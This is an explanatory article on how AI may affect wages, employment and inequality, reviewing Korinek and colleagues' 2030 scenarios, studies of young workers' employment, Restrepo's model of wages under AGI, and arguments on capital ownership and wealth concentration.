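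The average wage still rises in all three scenarios, by 9.7 percent in the extreme one, although it could fall if investors were slow to supply new machines. The average also hides large losses. Cognitive workers would earn slightly less in 2030 than in mid-2026, even though the economy would have grown by 40 percent over several years.

### Unemployment or lower pay

Employers who need fewer cognitive workers can pay them less or employ fewer of them. How much they do of each depends on how quickly wages adjust. Korinek and colleagues calculate the wage at which everyone still attached to cognitive work would have a job, and assume that half of the gap between actual pay and that wage remains after a year. They then rerun the extreme scenario with other values for that share.

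| Gap remaining after one year | Cognitive pay compared with no AI | Cognitive employment since mid-2026 | Cognitive unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (flexible wages) | −42.2% | −1.3% | 2.6% |
| 50% (main case) | −11.5% | −21.5% | 17.9% |
| 75% | −2.9% | −25.9% | 21.7% |
| 90% (very rigid wages) | +2.8% | −28.5% | 24.0% |

AI's abilities and firms' use of it are the same in every row. With flexible wages, almost all cognitive workers keep their jobs and their unemployment rate is slightly lower than today, but their pay falls by 42 percent. With very rigid wages, almost a quarter of cognitive workers are unemployed, and those who keep their jobs earn more than they would have without AI. A low unemployment rate would therefore not prove that displacement was small.

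Pay has to fall so far because tasks are complements in this model. With an elasticity of 0.5, making a cognitive task 10 percent cheaper raises demand for it by only about 5 percent. Halving lawyers' pay, for example, would not double the number of contracts a law firm has to review. If customers responded more strongly to lower prices, a smaller pay cut would keep the same number of people in work.

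Economists disagree about how rigid wages are. Employers usually reset base pay once a year and rarely cut it, which suggests wage rigidity near 90 percent. But new recruits' pay follows productivity closely, and displaced workers who find another job typically lose 10 to 20 percent of their earnings. Korinek and colleagues choose 50 percent because large shocks have made wages more flexible in the past. Pay cuts became common in 2009 and 2020, and real wages fell by several percent within two years during the inflation of 2021 to 2023.

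Korinek and colleagues take the size of the labour force as given, so in their model everyone without a job keeps looking for one. They note that in the past, much of the movement between occupations has involved people entering or leaving the labour force. A 60-year-old manager facing a 42 percent pay cut, for example, might well retire. Official unemployment could then be lower than in the table, and the rest of the displacement would show up only as a lower participation rate.

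### What the model leaves out, and who published it

Korinek and colleagues assume that robots stay much as they are. The second group of occupations can absorb displaced workers at higher pay only because AI cannot do physical work, and rapid progress in robotics would threaten those jobs too. This is largely why their analysis stops at 2030. They also leave out the effect of layoffs on spending. In an ordinary recession, people who lose their jobs buy less, and the firms that sold to them lay off more people. This effect could be a serious problem with almost 18 percent of cognitive workers unemployed. The analysis also omits catastrophic risks from AI and political reactions to it.

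Some simplifications make the transition look easier than it would be. The scenarios assume that everyone in a group earns the same wage and that an accountant who becomes an electrician immediately earns an electrician's full pay, but people who change occupation usually start near the bottom of the new pay range. Other assumptions could overstate the losses. New tasks might appear even in the extreme scenario, and governments might respond before unemployment reached 12 percent.

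The model comes from Anthropic, which sells AI and benefits if investors and customers believe that the technology will be powerful. Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) notes that an Anthropic cofounder, Jack Clark, leads the institute that published the model. Its starting values for reach and automation come from records of how people use Anthropic's own product, Claude. The working paper carries a disclaimer that its views are not necessarily the company's, and Peter McCrory, an Anthropic economist, told Axios in *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) that the scenarios "are not predetermined". Readers can partly check whether the conflict of interest affected the results, because the equations are public and an online tool lets anyone enter other numbers. However, nobody yet has data to check the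 inputs for 2030.

### What has happened to employment so far

The best-known evidence of displacement concerns young people. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP that cover between 3.5 and 5 million US employees a month. It sorts occupations into five equal groups by how much of the work a language model could do, and compares employment before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

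By June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds had fallen by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and risen by about 10 percent in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). This gap was 15 percent in July 2025 and has widened steadily since. Earlier versions of the study, based on data to July 2025, reported a relative fall of 13 percent, but that figure is not directly comparable because it came from a statistical model that adjusts for what happened at each firm.

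Firms have mostly hired fewer young workers into exposed jobs rather than dismissing those they already had, and young people now leave these jobs at a lower rate. Base pay has changed little. Experienced workers in the same occupations have no comparable employment gap, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces knowledge from textbooks more easily than knowledge from practice. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, while employment is flat or rising where they use it mainly as an assistant.

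This pattern is what one would expect if AI were displacing junior staff, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that it is. The most serious problem is that exposed occupations employ many graduates, who may be struggling for other reasons. Before adjustment, employment of young workers grew 18 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation cuts the difference to 9 points. Further adjustments for interest rates and remote work cut it to 8 points, with a margin of error that includes zero. Adjusting for gradu share could also remove part of a real effect, if AI most affects the kind of work that graduates do. The gap also appears in jobs that do not require a degree, which supports that reading.

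There are two other reasons for caution. Exposed and less exposed occupations were already diverging at times before ChatGPT, particularly during the pandemic, and the gap is smaller in national surveys than in the ADP data. High interest rates, however, are a less convincing explanation than they once were, because the gap has kept growing long after rates peaked.

Denmark offers a more direct test, because its statistical office can link surveys of AI use to official records of pay and hours. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers in late 2024, across 11 exposed occupations including software development, accounting and customer support. They compared the earnings and hours of chatbot users with those of similar non-users, before and after chatbots arrived. Two years after ChatGPT's release, using a chatbot had no measurable effect on either,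 and the estimates are precise enough to rule out an average effect larger than 2 percent.

Employment has also fallen among young Danes in occupations exposed to AI. But Humlum and Vestergaard find that the decline was no larger at workplaces that encouraged staff to use chatbots than at those that did not. If AI were replacing junior staff at the firms that use it, employment should have fallen more at the workplaces that encouraged chatbot use. This is the strongest evidence against blaming AI for the first part of the fall in young people's employment.

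However, this comparison is only between more and less AI use, because about 40 percent of workers had tried chatbots at work even where their employer did nothing to promote them. It would also miss any effect that was the same in workplaces that promoted chatbots and those that didn't, for example if firms everywhere stopped recruiting juniors because they expected AI to improve. The records end in December 2024, before AI agents could finish long jobs by themselves.

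The Danish survey also gives a rare view of reinstatement as it happens. About 17 percent of chatbot users at workplaces that promoted the tools had taken on entirely new tasks, such as checking AI output or writing rules for its use, compared with 8 percent at other workplaces. Most users, 85 percent, spent the time they saved on other parts of their job, like the clerks who handle more claims. Whether the new tasks will last is uncertain, because better AI might be able to do the checking.

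*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026) compares 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 and reports that real wage growth fell by 6.7 percent in those that use AI most, with no detectable change in employment. This is the reverse of what Brynjolfsson and colleagues find for young workers. The lowest paid lose the most, and top earners lose nothing. But low-paid workers had unusually fast wage growth during the labour shortages of 2021 and 2022, so a slowdown afterwards might have happened without AI. Edlich and Slok work for the asset manager Apollo, and no other study discussed here has found the same pattern.

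Studies of the whole economy find little displacement. In October 2025, researchers from Yale's Budget Lab and Brookings examined how the mix of occupations had changed in the 33 months since ChatGPT's release, and Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* describes the result as broad stability. On October 14, 2026, the Budget Lab still found no clear link between AI use and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). Brynjolfsson and colleagues also see no sign of widespread displacement. In their data, total employment has grown by about 6 percent since November 2022, and by about 4 percent in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

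These results are compatible with a real fall in employment among young people. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, and 57 percent of them were in the more exposed occupations in 2022. An 11 percent fall in employment among young workers in those occupations reduces total employment by about 0.6 percent at most. Ordinary changes in the economy can easily hide an effect of that size.

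### Why quiet data fit both a modest and an extreme scenario

Korinek and colleagues start all three scenarios from the same estimates for mid-2026. AI affects 14 percent of the economy's tasks (its reach), and people use it for 10 percent of the instances of those tasks (its diffusion), so it takes part in 1.4 percent of all work. The 10 percent is a judgement based on Census Bureau surveys. In late 2025, 18 percent of firms used AI, but most used it for only a few tasks. Reach and diffusion then follow S-shaped curves, which rise slowly, speed up and level off near a ceiling. The starting and final values determine each curve, and the product of the two curves is AI's share of all work at any date.

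| AI's share of all work | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | 1.4% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Mid-2027 | 1.9% | 2.8% | 4.5% |
| Mid-2028 | 2.6% | 5.3% | 11.6% |
| Mid-2029 | 3.5% | 9.3% | 23.3% |
| Start of 2030 | 4.0% | 12.0% | 30.0% |

Even if the extreme scenario were correct, workers would have lost only about 1.3 percent of their tasks by mid-2026. In the model's normal labour market, 0.92 percent of workers leave their jobs every month. Several years of displacement would thus equal about six weeks of ordinary turnover, and firms could manage most of it by not replacing people who leave. The result would look much like what Brynjolfsson and colleagues have found, with less hiring of juniors, few layoffs and no visible change in total employment. It would also look much like the modest scenario, in which AI takes over some entry-level work but little more.

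The low unemployment of late 2026 is therefore poor evidence either for or against a large displacement by 2030. Korinek and colleagues gave all their scenarios the same present-day conditions, so today's data cannot confirm any of them. The data do contradict the claim that AI has already caused mass unemployment.

These scenarios can be tested because they have dates. If AI still took part in less than 3 percent of all work in mid-2028, the extreme scenario would need a tenfold increase in eighteen months. Unemployment among cognitive workers would be a less reliable guide, since flexible wages could keep it low. Economists would also need to track these workers' pay, how many young people firms hire and how many older people leave the labour force.

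## Wages and work if machines can do every task

Even the extreme scenario for 2030 leaves people all physical work and more than half of cognitive work. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo studies a much later economy. He assumes that AGI exists in his broad sense, meaning that a finite amount of compute can do any kind of work, and that the world's compute grows without limit. People still work for pay, but their pay no longer rises in step with output, and their share of income falls towards zero.

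### Bottleneck and supplementary work

Restrepo divides work into bottleneck work and supplementary work. An economy cannot keep growing without more bottleneck work, unless the value of that work rises without limit. His examples include producing energy, feeding people, delivering goods and advancing science. The amount of supplementary work can stay fixed while the rest of the economy grows, and its price stays within bounds. He suggests hospitality, the arts, customer support and perhaps academic economics as examples, but which work is supplementary depends on what people in the future want.

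Machines eventually take on all bottleneck work, which is the work the economy needs more of in order to keep growing. Suppose that only people repair power lines. The number of people is limited, while growing compute produces more and more of everything else, so each extra repair becomes more valuable. Eventually a repair is worth more than whatever the same compute produces elsewhere, and the owners of compute use some of it to repair power lines. People may go on repairing them alongside the machines, but the economy no longer depends on those people. Only supplementary work, which growth does not require, can be left entirely to people, because its value never rises enough to justify using compute for it.

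If machines can do every task, people and machines combine differently. A simple example is an economy with 100 workers and two tasks, farming and transport. Output is the square root of the product of the amounts of farming and transport. One unit of compute does as much of a task as one worker, if people know how to automate that task.

| | Compute | Output | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
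| No machines | 0 | 50 | 0.5 | 100% |
| Machines can do transport only | 10,000 | 1,000 | 5 | 50% |
| Machines can do both tasks | 10,000 | 5,050 | 0.5 | 1% |

In the second row, output is √(100 × 10,000) = 1,000. More compute makes each farmer more valuable because the contributions of people and machines are multiplied together. In the third row, the 100 workers and 10,000 units of compute form a single pool of 10,100, and half of it goes to each task. Output is 5,050, about five times as much as in the second row. But an extra worker now adds only 0.5, the same as an extra unit of compute, so the wage falls by 90 percent.

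Restrepo proves that the same thing happens whatever the original relationship between tasks. If all work is bottleneck work, output becomes

*Y* = *A* × (*Q* + *H*)

where *Q* is machine compute, *H* is the compute it would take to replace all human workers, and *A* is what one unit of compute produces (0.5 in the example). A worker's wage is *A* times the compute needed to replace that worker. If an hour of a translator's work takes 15 dollars of compute to replace, no employer will pay the translator more than 15 dollars. The wage stays above zero because the compute has other uses.

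Supplementary work pays even less. People keep these jobs only where they cost less than the compute that would replace them, so their wages must be below the ceiling. Such jobs can be stable, but their pay does not keep rising. Restrepo calls the survival of most jobs only an "intriguing possibility", although *A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs* (Lichtenberg, 2026) presents it as his conclusion. Restrepo's model does not determine how much of today's work is supplementary.

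The ceiling can rise if *A* does. When Restrepo adds automated science to the model, better technology makes each unit of compute more productive. Wages then grow too, but more slowly than output.

### A limit on the labour share

Labour's share of income in this model cannot exceed the human share of all computing capacity, *H*/(*Q* + *H*). If each brain performs 10¹⁷ operations a second, the middle of Restrepo's range, 8 billion people have a capacity of 8 × 10²⁶. If machines had the same capacity, labour's share could be at most 50 percent. If they had a hundred times as much, 8 × 10²⁸, the limit would be 1/101, or about 1 percent.

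At today's machine capacity of 10²¹, labour could still receive almost all income under the formula. Capacity would have to grow 80-million-fold to bring the upper limit on labour's share down to 1 percent. That would take about 71 years if capacity grew at 29 percent a year, as it did from 1980 to 2007. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate that the computing power of Nvidia's chips has doubled about every ten months over the last six years, and at that rate it would take 22 years. If a brain does ten times as much computation as assumed, the 71 years would lengthen by nine and the 22 years by three. A bigger uncertainty is whether a machine needs about as much computation as a brain to do the same job.

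Growth in compute may also slow. *Discussion*, a response to Restrepo by Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), criticises him for taking this growth as given. The yearly improvement in microprocessor performance fell from 52 percent in 1994–2003 to 4 percent in 2015–2018. The specialised chips that run AI have kept improving for longer, but they face the same physical limits. *Discussion* also cites a study of computer vision in which people stay cheaper than machines for decades, even if the cost of automation halves every year. Slower progress would postpone Restrepo's end state, and if compute stopped growing, the economy might never reach it.

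A labour share of 1 percent would not necessarily make workers poorer. If output per person had grown sixtyfold, 1 percent of it would equal 60 percent of today's output per person. The remaining 99 percent would go to the owners of compute.

### Comparative advantage

Some economists reply that people will always have a comparative advantage in something. In an hour, a robot might do 100 sets of accounts or 4 haircuts, while a person does one of either. The robot is better at both, but its lead is smaller in haircuts, so people should cut hair. If the robot costs 40 dollars an hour, each haircut costs 10 dollars and each set of accounts costs 40 cents. A person can therefore earn up to 10 dollars an hour as a hairdresser but only 40 cents as an accountant.

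Now suppose a better robot does 20 haircuts an hour for the same 40 dollars. People still have a comparative advantage in haircuts, but they can earn no more than 2 dollars an hour. Under the principle of comparative advantage, people will always have something useful to do, but the wage could be too low to live on. Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, makes this point with horses, which have kept their comparative advantages over people but lost most of their economic value to the combustion engine.

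Comparative advantage also does not reserve any whole occupation for people. In *We Wont Be Missed*, the slides for his paper, Restrepo considers a world in which AI makes the bread and people make the wine. As compute grew, bread output would keep rising while wine output stayed the same, and it would become worthwhile to have AI make wine too. Similarly, in David Ricardo's original theory of trade, a large enough country makes both goods.

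### Would average wages end up higher or lower?

Restrepo nevertheless finds that average wages end up at least as high as they were before AGI. If 1 percent of workers, with the same mix of skills as everyone else, moved to a zone without AGI and produced as people did before, they would earn the old average wage. If that wage were higher than the current average, the move would raise total output, so in a competitive economy it would already have happened. Workers with particular skills could still earn less than before.

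However, "before" here means an economy with no compute at all. In the farming and transport example, that is the first row, where the wage is 0.5. Today's partly automated economy is more like the second row, where the wage is 5. Thompson and colleagues object that a gain compared with no automation does not show that workers would gain compared with today. They add that wages have usually fallen when machines took over the most expert part of a job. They also doubt that workers would still be paid what they contribute to output if the owners of AI gained overwhelming political power.

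Trammell and Korinek show how better robots could lower wages even while output grows. In their example, robots produce goods alone in one sector, and people work with equipment such as tractors and computers in another. When robots improve, investors earn more from robots than from tractors, so they move their capital. People are left with less equipment and produce less. Trammell and Korinek call such technology labour-depleting. Once robots are good enough to attract capital, the wage is proportional to

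*B* / *A*^(*α*/(1 − *α*))

where *B* is the productivity of workers, *A* is now the productivity of robots, and *α* is capital's share of income in the sector that employs people. If *α* is one third, the exponent is one half. Doubling the productivity of robots then cuts wages by 29 percent, unless workers become more productive too. For wages to rise, *B* must grow more than half as fast as *A*. A zone without robots would not rescue these workers, because they would need tractors there as well, and the owners of capital would rather build robots.

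Scarce land and energy could also lower wages. Trammell and Korinek compare the arrival of humanoid robots to immigration by people with the same skills as the natives. Without limits on land and energy, wages are unchanged once there is enough equipment for everyone. But if land is fixed, each new robot leaves less land per worker, so an additional worker, human or robot, produces less. The table assumes that all technological progress goes into machines and that land earns 5 percent of income where it is scarce.

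| | Land and energy plentiful | Land and energy scarce |
|---|---|---|
| Machines are imperfect substitutes for people (elasticity above one) | Wages rise rapidly | Wages rise if the elasticity is below 20 |
| Machines are perfect substitutes | Wages stagnate | Wages fall towards zero |

The labour share goes to zero in all four cases. The threshold of 20 is very high, so in this model scarce land lowers wages only if machines are nearly perfect substitutes for people. But Restrepo assumes roughly that, and he accepts that his argument fails if people and AI compete for other scarce resources. He expects the losses to be limited because AGI would also help expand the supply of land and energy. He adds that wages and land rents together would still rise, though workers who own no land could be worse off.

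### Wages that rise and then collapse

These results mostly concern where wages end up, while Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model how wages change along the way. They rank tasks by how much computation a machine needs to do them, and machines can do more complex tasks as computing improves. Early on, automation raises wages, because plentiful capital does the automated tasks and people concentrate on the rest. Later it lowers them, because too many people compete for too few remaining tasks. Investment pushes wages up throughout, so whether they rise or fall depends on how fast automation proceeds relative to the accumulation of capital.

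People stay scarcer than machines as long as

*K*/*L* > *Φ*/(1 − *Φ*)

where *K*/*L* is capital per worker, in units that each do as much of an automated task as one person, and *Φ* is the share of tasks that machines can do. Korinek and Suh start with 4.6 units of capital per worker and 61 percent of tasks automated. If capital stayed at that level, the condition would fail at 82 percent. Beyond that point some people have to work at tasks that machines can also do, and a worker earns no more than a unit of capital. Wages can therefore collapse while almost a fifth of tasks still need a human being.

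| Scenario | Automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year, without end | Rise indefinitely |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, the rest slowly | Collapse, then recover from about year 9 |

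Output grows by about 2 percent a year in the first scenario and eventually by 18 percent a year in the two AGI scenarios. *Scenario Planning for an AGI Future* (Korinek, 2023) gives each of the first three scenarios a probability of more than 10 percent. In the fourth scenario, wages recover because investment catches up and some tasks still need people.

With the parameter values used, wages in the AGI scenarios end about 64 percent below their starting level. This number deserves little weight because, as Trammell and Korinek point out, the data used to set the parameters are equally consistent with other values, which would give a different wage after full automation. The early rise in wages is more robust. *Resolving the automation paradox*, a 2026 paper that uses a different method, also estimates that more automation today would raise average wages while lowering the labour share.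 Rising wages in the coming years would therefore not rule out a later collapse.

Even on the business-as-usual path, wages peak after about ten years if Korinek and Suh add a fixed resource that earns 10 percent of income. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), wages eventually stagnate when tasks are strong complements. Demand shifts towards the work that machines do badly, but the people doing that work generate data from which AI learns to replace them. In another of Korinek and Suh's extensions, however, automated research speeds up technological progress so much that wages recover after their collapse.

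In Restrepo's model, how suddenly wages fall depends on what limits automation. If compute is scarce, machines take over gradually and total wages rise throughout. If compute is plentiful and only the know-how is missing, an occupation can earn a large premium until somebody automates its last task, when its pay drops abruptly.

### Work that may stay human

The ceiling on wages disappears if buyers insist on a human being, because then no amount of compute can replace the worker. Thompson and colleagues give the example of athletes, whose struggle and achievement spectators pay to see. Korinek adds care, religion and the oversight of AI. He also lists reasons for employing people that he expects to be more temporary, such as the time it takes to build machines, know-how that nobody has written down, customers' mistrust of machines, and laws that require a human doctor or judge.

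In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the economist Alex Imas, of the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind, offered a way to tell these cases apart. People wanted what horses provided, such as transport, and did not mind when an engine provided it instead. A human worker is different if replacing the worker makes the product itself less valuable.

Restrepo's imagined AI therapist would suit a patient who mainly wants panic attacks to stop, but not one who wants another person to understand their grief. Many patients probably want some of both. Korinek expects that as AI improves, they will have to give up more and more quality to see a human, so demand for human therapists could decline without disappearing.

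Trammell and Korinek note that total spending on horses has fluctuated since motor vehicles arrived but has not approached zero. People who want to go riding still need horses. But the surviving market for horses does not show that demand for human company could support billions of workers.

Some evidence suggests that buyers care who made a product. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas describes an experiment in which people bid for art prints. Bidders valued a human-made print 44 percent more when it was the only copy than when it was one of many, compared with 21 percent more for an AI-made print. This supports his idea of a "relational sector", in which the human is part of what customers buy, and he extends it to nurses, teachers and therapists. But the maker matters most in art, and an experiment on exclusive prints is weak evidence of whether patients would refuse a better AI nurse.

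The effect on pay depends on how much of their income people would spend on work they want a human to do. Suppose an economy produces 100 and pays 60 in wages. Output then grows tenfold, and people earn wages only from this kind of work. If buyers spend 10 percent of their income on it, wages total 100 and the average worker earns two thirds more than before, even though labour's share of income has fallen from 60 to 10 percent. If they spend 5 percent, wages total 50 and the average worker earns less than before.

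Imas expects the share to be substantial, because people buy different things as they get richer. Farming employed about 40 percent of American workers in 1900 and employs less than 2 percent today, while services have grown. He cites research that attributes more than three quarters of such shifts to rising incomes rather than changing prices. But people have bought many services from humans because no machine could provide them, so we can't tell from this history how much they would pay just to have a human do the work.

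Trammell told Patel that he expects the share to stay negligible, although it could go either way. A Mongolian economist in 1400 might have predicted that people with all the horses, yurts and yogurt they wanted would spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people invented new things to buy. If machines keep adding new products faster than people invent new human services, spending will shift to what machines make. Imas agrees that this could happen and says economists lack the demand data to settle the question.

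Even strong demand might enrich only a few people. Restrepo doubts that art and sport are bottlenecks, since cultures value different things, and remarks that the American football star Tom Brady "would be a poor Colombian". If everyone did come to value one art form without limit, only its top performers would earn wages that kept rising.

Society could also reserve work for people by law. Korinek and Suh call roles such as priest, judge and lawmaker "nostalgic jobs", which people might keep even when machines could do them. In a version of their 20-year scenario, a government that wants the fastest possible wage growth starts restricting automation in year 14. Wages then keep rising instead of collapsing, but the economy eventually produces only a small fraction of what it could have.

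Korinek argues that only people can ultimately judge whether AI is doing what people want. If so, oversight is more likely than most work to remain human. The number of jobs it would provide depends on how the need for it grows. There would be few if a small group could set the goals for any number of machines. But if every increase in output needed more human checking, oversight would be a bottleneck that machines could not remove, and overseers' wages would rise with the economy.

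## Extreme inequality and the ownership of capital

In the limit of Restrepo's model, almost all income goes to the owners of compute, so what people can afford depends on what they own. Warnings about AI and inequality can refer to a falling labour share, wider wage gaps, more concentrated wealth or a growing gap between rich and poor countries, and these can change independently. In the extreme scenario for 2030, wages rise for electricians and cooks but fall for office and professional workers. Because office and professional workers earn more on average today, the gap between the two groups could narrow at first even as the labour share fell.

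### From the labour share to people's incomes

Suppose an economy has two households and a total income of 100, and each household earns half of all wages. The table shows their incomes before and after the labour share halves.

| Who owns the capital | Labour share 60% | Labour share 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Each household owns half | 50 and 50 | 50 and 50 |
| One household owns three quarters | 40 and 60 | 32.5 and 67.5 |
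| One household owns everything | 30 and 70 | 15 and 85 |

If households own equal amounts of capital, each loses 15 in wages and gains 15 from capital, so its total income stays the same. The income gap widens when ownership is unequal, and it widens most when one household owns all the capital. A falling labour share therefore raises inequality between people only to the extent that they own unequal amounts of capital.

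Wealth in the United States is distributed more unequally than income. Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, put the US figure at 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. The richest 1 percent of households own 54 percent of household-held shares in public companies, while the poorest half own 1 percent.

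If wages disappeared and every dollar of wealth earned the same return, income would become as unequal as wealth is now. Trammell and Patel expect income to become even more unequal, because much of poorer families' wealth is in their homes. A cheap house near Kansas City contributes nothing to making chips or robots, whereas company shares are a claim on the profits of firms that do.

### Higher returns to wealth

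The two-household example assumes that ownership is fixed, but automation could also change who owns capital. Moll, Rachel and Restrepo (2022) find in *Uneven Growth* that this effect is much larger than the simple shift of income from wages to capital.

In textbook growth models, a higher return attracts so much saving that it eventually falls back to its old level, and workers end up with all the gains from automation. Moll and colleagues instead assume that families start with only their wages, build up wealth, and lose all of it at random moments, for example when a business fails or an heir spends everything. Because wealth keeps disappearing, families hold more capital only if the return stays higher. Automation increases the demand for capital, so it raises the return permanently, to

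*r* = *ρ* + *p* × *σ* × *α*

Here *ρ* is the return at which families would keep their wealth constant, *p* is the yearly rate at which they lose their fortunes, *σ* measures how much they dislike postponing spending, and *α* is capital's share of income after depreciation. When *α* rises, the return rises and surviving fortunes grow faster.

At the top, incomes and fortunes then follow a power law. Of everything that the richest 10 percent have, the richest 1 percent have a share of

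0.1^(1 − *η*)

In the simplest version of the model, *η* equals *α*. As capital's share of income approaches 100 percent, the richest 1 percent therefore own almost everything the richest tenth own.

A fuller version that adds risky investments fits US data better. In it, the automation of routine jobs since 1980 raises *η* for income from 0.54 to 0.65, which lifts the top 1 percent's share of the top tenth's income from about 35 to 45 percent. This rise in *η* is three quarters of the increase that Piketty, Saez and Zucman estimate from US data. But Moll and colleagues set the amount of automation so that it explains the whole fall in the labour share. If market power or trade caused part of that fall, automation explains less of the inequality too.

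Falling interest rates on government bonds since 1980 are weak evidence against the theory, because wealthy investors mostly hold shares and businesses. Moll and colleagues estimate that the overall return on investors' wealth rose by 0.5 to 2 percentage points.

Korinek and colleagues use the same idea in their scenarios for 2030. Their measure of how readily capital expands is its supply elasticity, the percentage by which the capital stock grows when the rental price of capital rises by 1 percent. The table shows the results of rerunning their extreme scenario with different elasticities. All figures except the return and the labour share are relative to an economy without AI.

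| Elasticity of capital supply | 1 | 3 (main case) | 6 | Perfectly elastic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | +21.3% | +32.4% | +37.2% | +43.3% |
| Average wage | −9.2% | +9.7% | +18.3% | +30.1% |
| Capital stock | +33.5% | +56.3% | +67.1% | +82.2% |
| Yearly return on capital | 10.3% | 8.3% | 7.5% | 6.5% |
| Labour share | 41.2% | 45.2% | 46.9% | 49.1% |

Average wages are 9 percent lower than without AI if the supply of capital is slow to expand, and 30 percent higher if it is perfectly elastic. The same productivity gain has to cover both wages and the rental price of capital, so each 1 percent increase in the rental price lowers wages by about two thirds of a percent.

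Owners' income before depreciation (GDP multiplied by the capital share) rises by roughly 80 percent in every column. Workers' total income varies much more, from 17 percent below its level without AI to 17 percent above. Slow investment hurts workers without making owners as a group any richer, although owners need fewer machines to earn the same income. The table holds the spread of AI constant, but in practice a shortage of machines would probably also slow the adoption of AI.

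The estimate by Moll and colleagues corresponds to an elasticity of about 6. Korinek and colleagues use 3 because the higher figure describes an economy that has had decades to adjust.

### Wage gaps and market power

AI's effect on workers' wages depends largely on whether it competes with them or complements their work. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) models an economy in which people still build the AI. In the model, translators and routine programmers compete with AI, so their wages fall as it gets cheaper. Doctors and teachers, whose work AI complements, see their wages rise in line with GDP. The wages of the engineers who build AI rise faster than GDP.

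While AI is spreading, the ratio of engineers' wages to translators' wages depends only on how productive AI is, not on how many people do each job, so retraining translators as engineers would help those who retrained but would not narrow the gap. The engineers' advantage would disappear if AI learned to build AI, which the model rules out.

Jackson and Kanik also consider what happens if a single company controls AI. The company charges more, so other firms use less AI. Translators lose less and engineers gain less, which narrows the wage gap. But total output is lower, and part of it goes to the company's owners as monopoly profit. Market power could therefore reduce wage inequality while increasing wealth inequality.

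Whether AI companies will keep large profits is uncertain. Trammell and Patel point out that the developers of a new technology have usually captured little of its value. Most of the gains from railways, for example, went to people who bought and sold the goods that trains carried. But private companies, whose shares are not sold on the stock market, now hold 19 percent of US corporate capital, up from 8 percent in 2000. Many AI companies do much of their growing while private, when large investors can buy shares and ordinary savers mostly cannot.

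### Trammell and Patel's argument

Thomas Piketty argued in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) that inequality tends to grow from generation to generation because the rich save more and earn higher returns, unless wars, spendthrift heirs or redistribution interrupt it. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, but that his argument will probably hold in the future.

Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past because capital and labour complement each other. When the rich accumulated capital, returns fell and wages rose, which limited how unequal incomes could become through accumulation alone. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found strong evidence that capital does not easily replace labour, at least in the United States.

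For the future, they assume that machines can replace people in nearly all production. This assumption allows a few human jobs to remain, as long as most buyers accept a machine-made alternative. Adding machines would then no longer raise the value of workers much, and capital's share of income would approach 100 percent. Ownership of capital is already very unequal.

Even under these assumptions, inequality would settle at a high level rather than grow forever if everyone saved the same fraction of their income, earned the same return, paid the same tax rate and suffered no losses of wealth. Trammell and Patel illustrate this level with a Gini coefficient of 0.95 for income. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

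Inequality keeps growing only if some people persistently save more or earn higher returns. Suppose two families start with equal fortunes that earn 10 percent a year, and one reinvests 80 percent of its income while the other reinvests half. After 50 years the thriftier family is four times as rich as the other, and after a century almost 17 times. In the past, returns would have fallen as capital became plentiful, slowing the growth of both fortunes. Trammell and Patel argue that returns would no longer fall this way under full automation.

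Finally, the fortunes must stay intact, which requires governments to protect property and redistribute little. Almost everything would then eventually belong to the people who were richest when automation arrived, or to their heirs, and especially to those who saved most. Trammell and Patel see steeply progressive capital taxes, coordinated between countries, as essentially the only way to prevent this.

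### Objections and replies

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, doubts that returns on capital would stay high enough for its share of income to approach 100 percent. If workers still earn something, that would require capital to grow without limit, so each additional machine would always have to earn more than its yearly loss of value plus the 3 to 5 percent that savers require. AI hardware can lose 30 percent of its value in a year, mostly because better hardware replaces it, so an additional machine would have to earn at least 33 percent a year, however many already existed. Rapid progress makes machines better at replacing people but also makes them obsolete sooner. If returns eventually fell below the required level, capital's share might stop rising at 70 or 80 percent.

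Whether machines could exceed that threshold depends on how fast they can build copies of themselves. In Trammell and Korinek's simplest model, the return on capital before depreciation is the number of new machines that one machine can build in a year. If a copy took a year to build, including all the mining and manufacturing involved, the return would be 100 percent. If it took four years, the return would be 25 percent, which is too low. The 30 percent loss of value also applies to chips, while buildings and power plants last much longer.

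Albrecht has a good objection to the claim that wealth would concentrate without limit, but inequality could be extreme well short of that. If capital earned 75 percent of all income and people owned it as unequally as Americans own shares, capital alone would give the richest tenth about 70 percent of all income.

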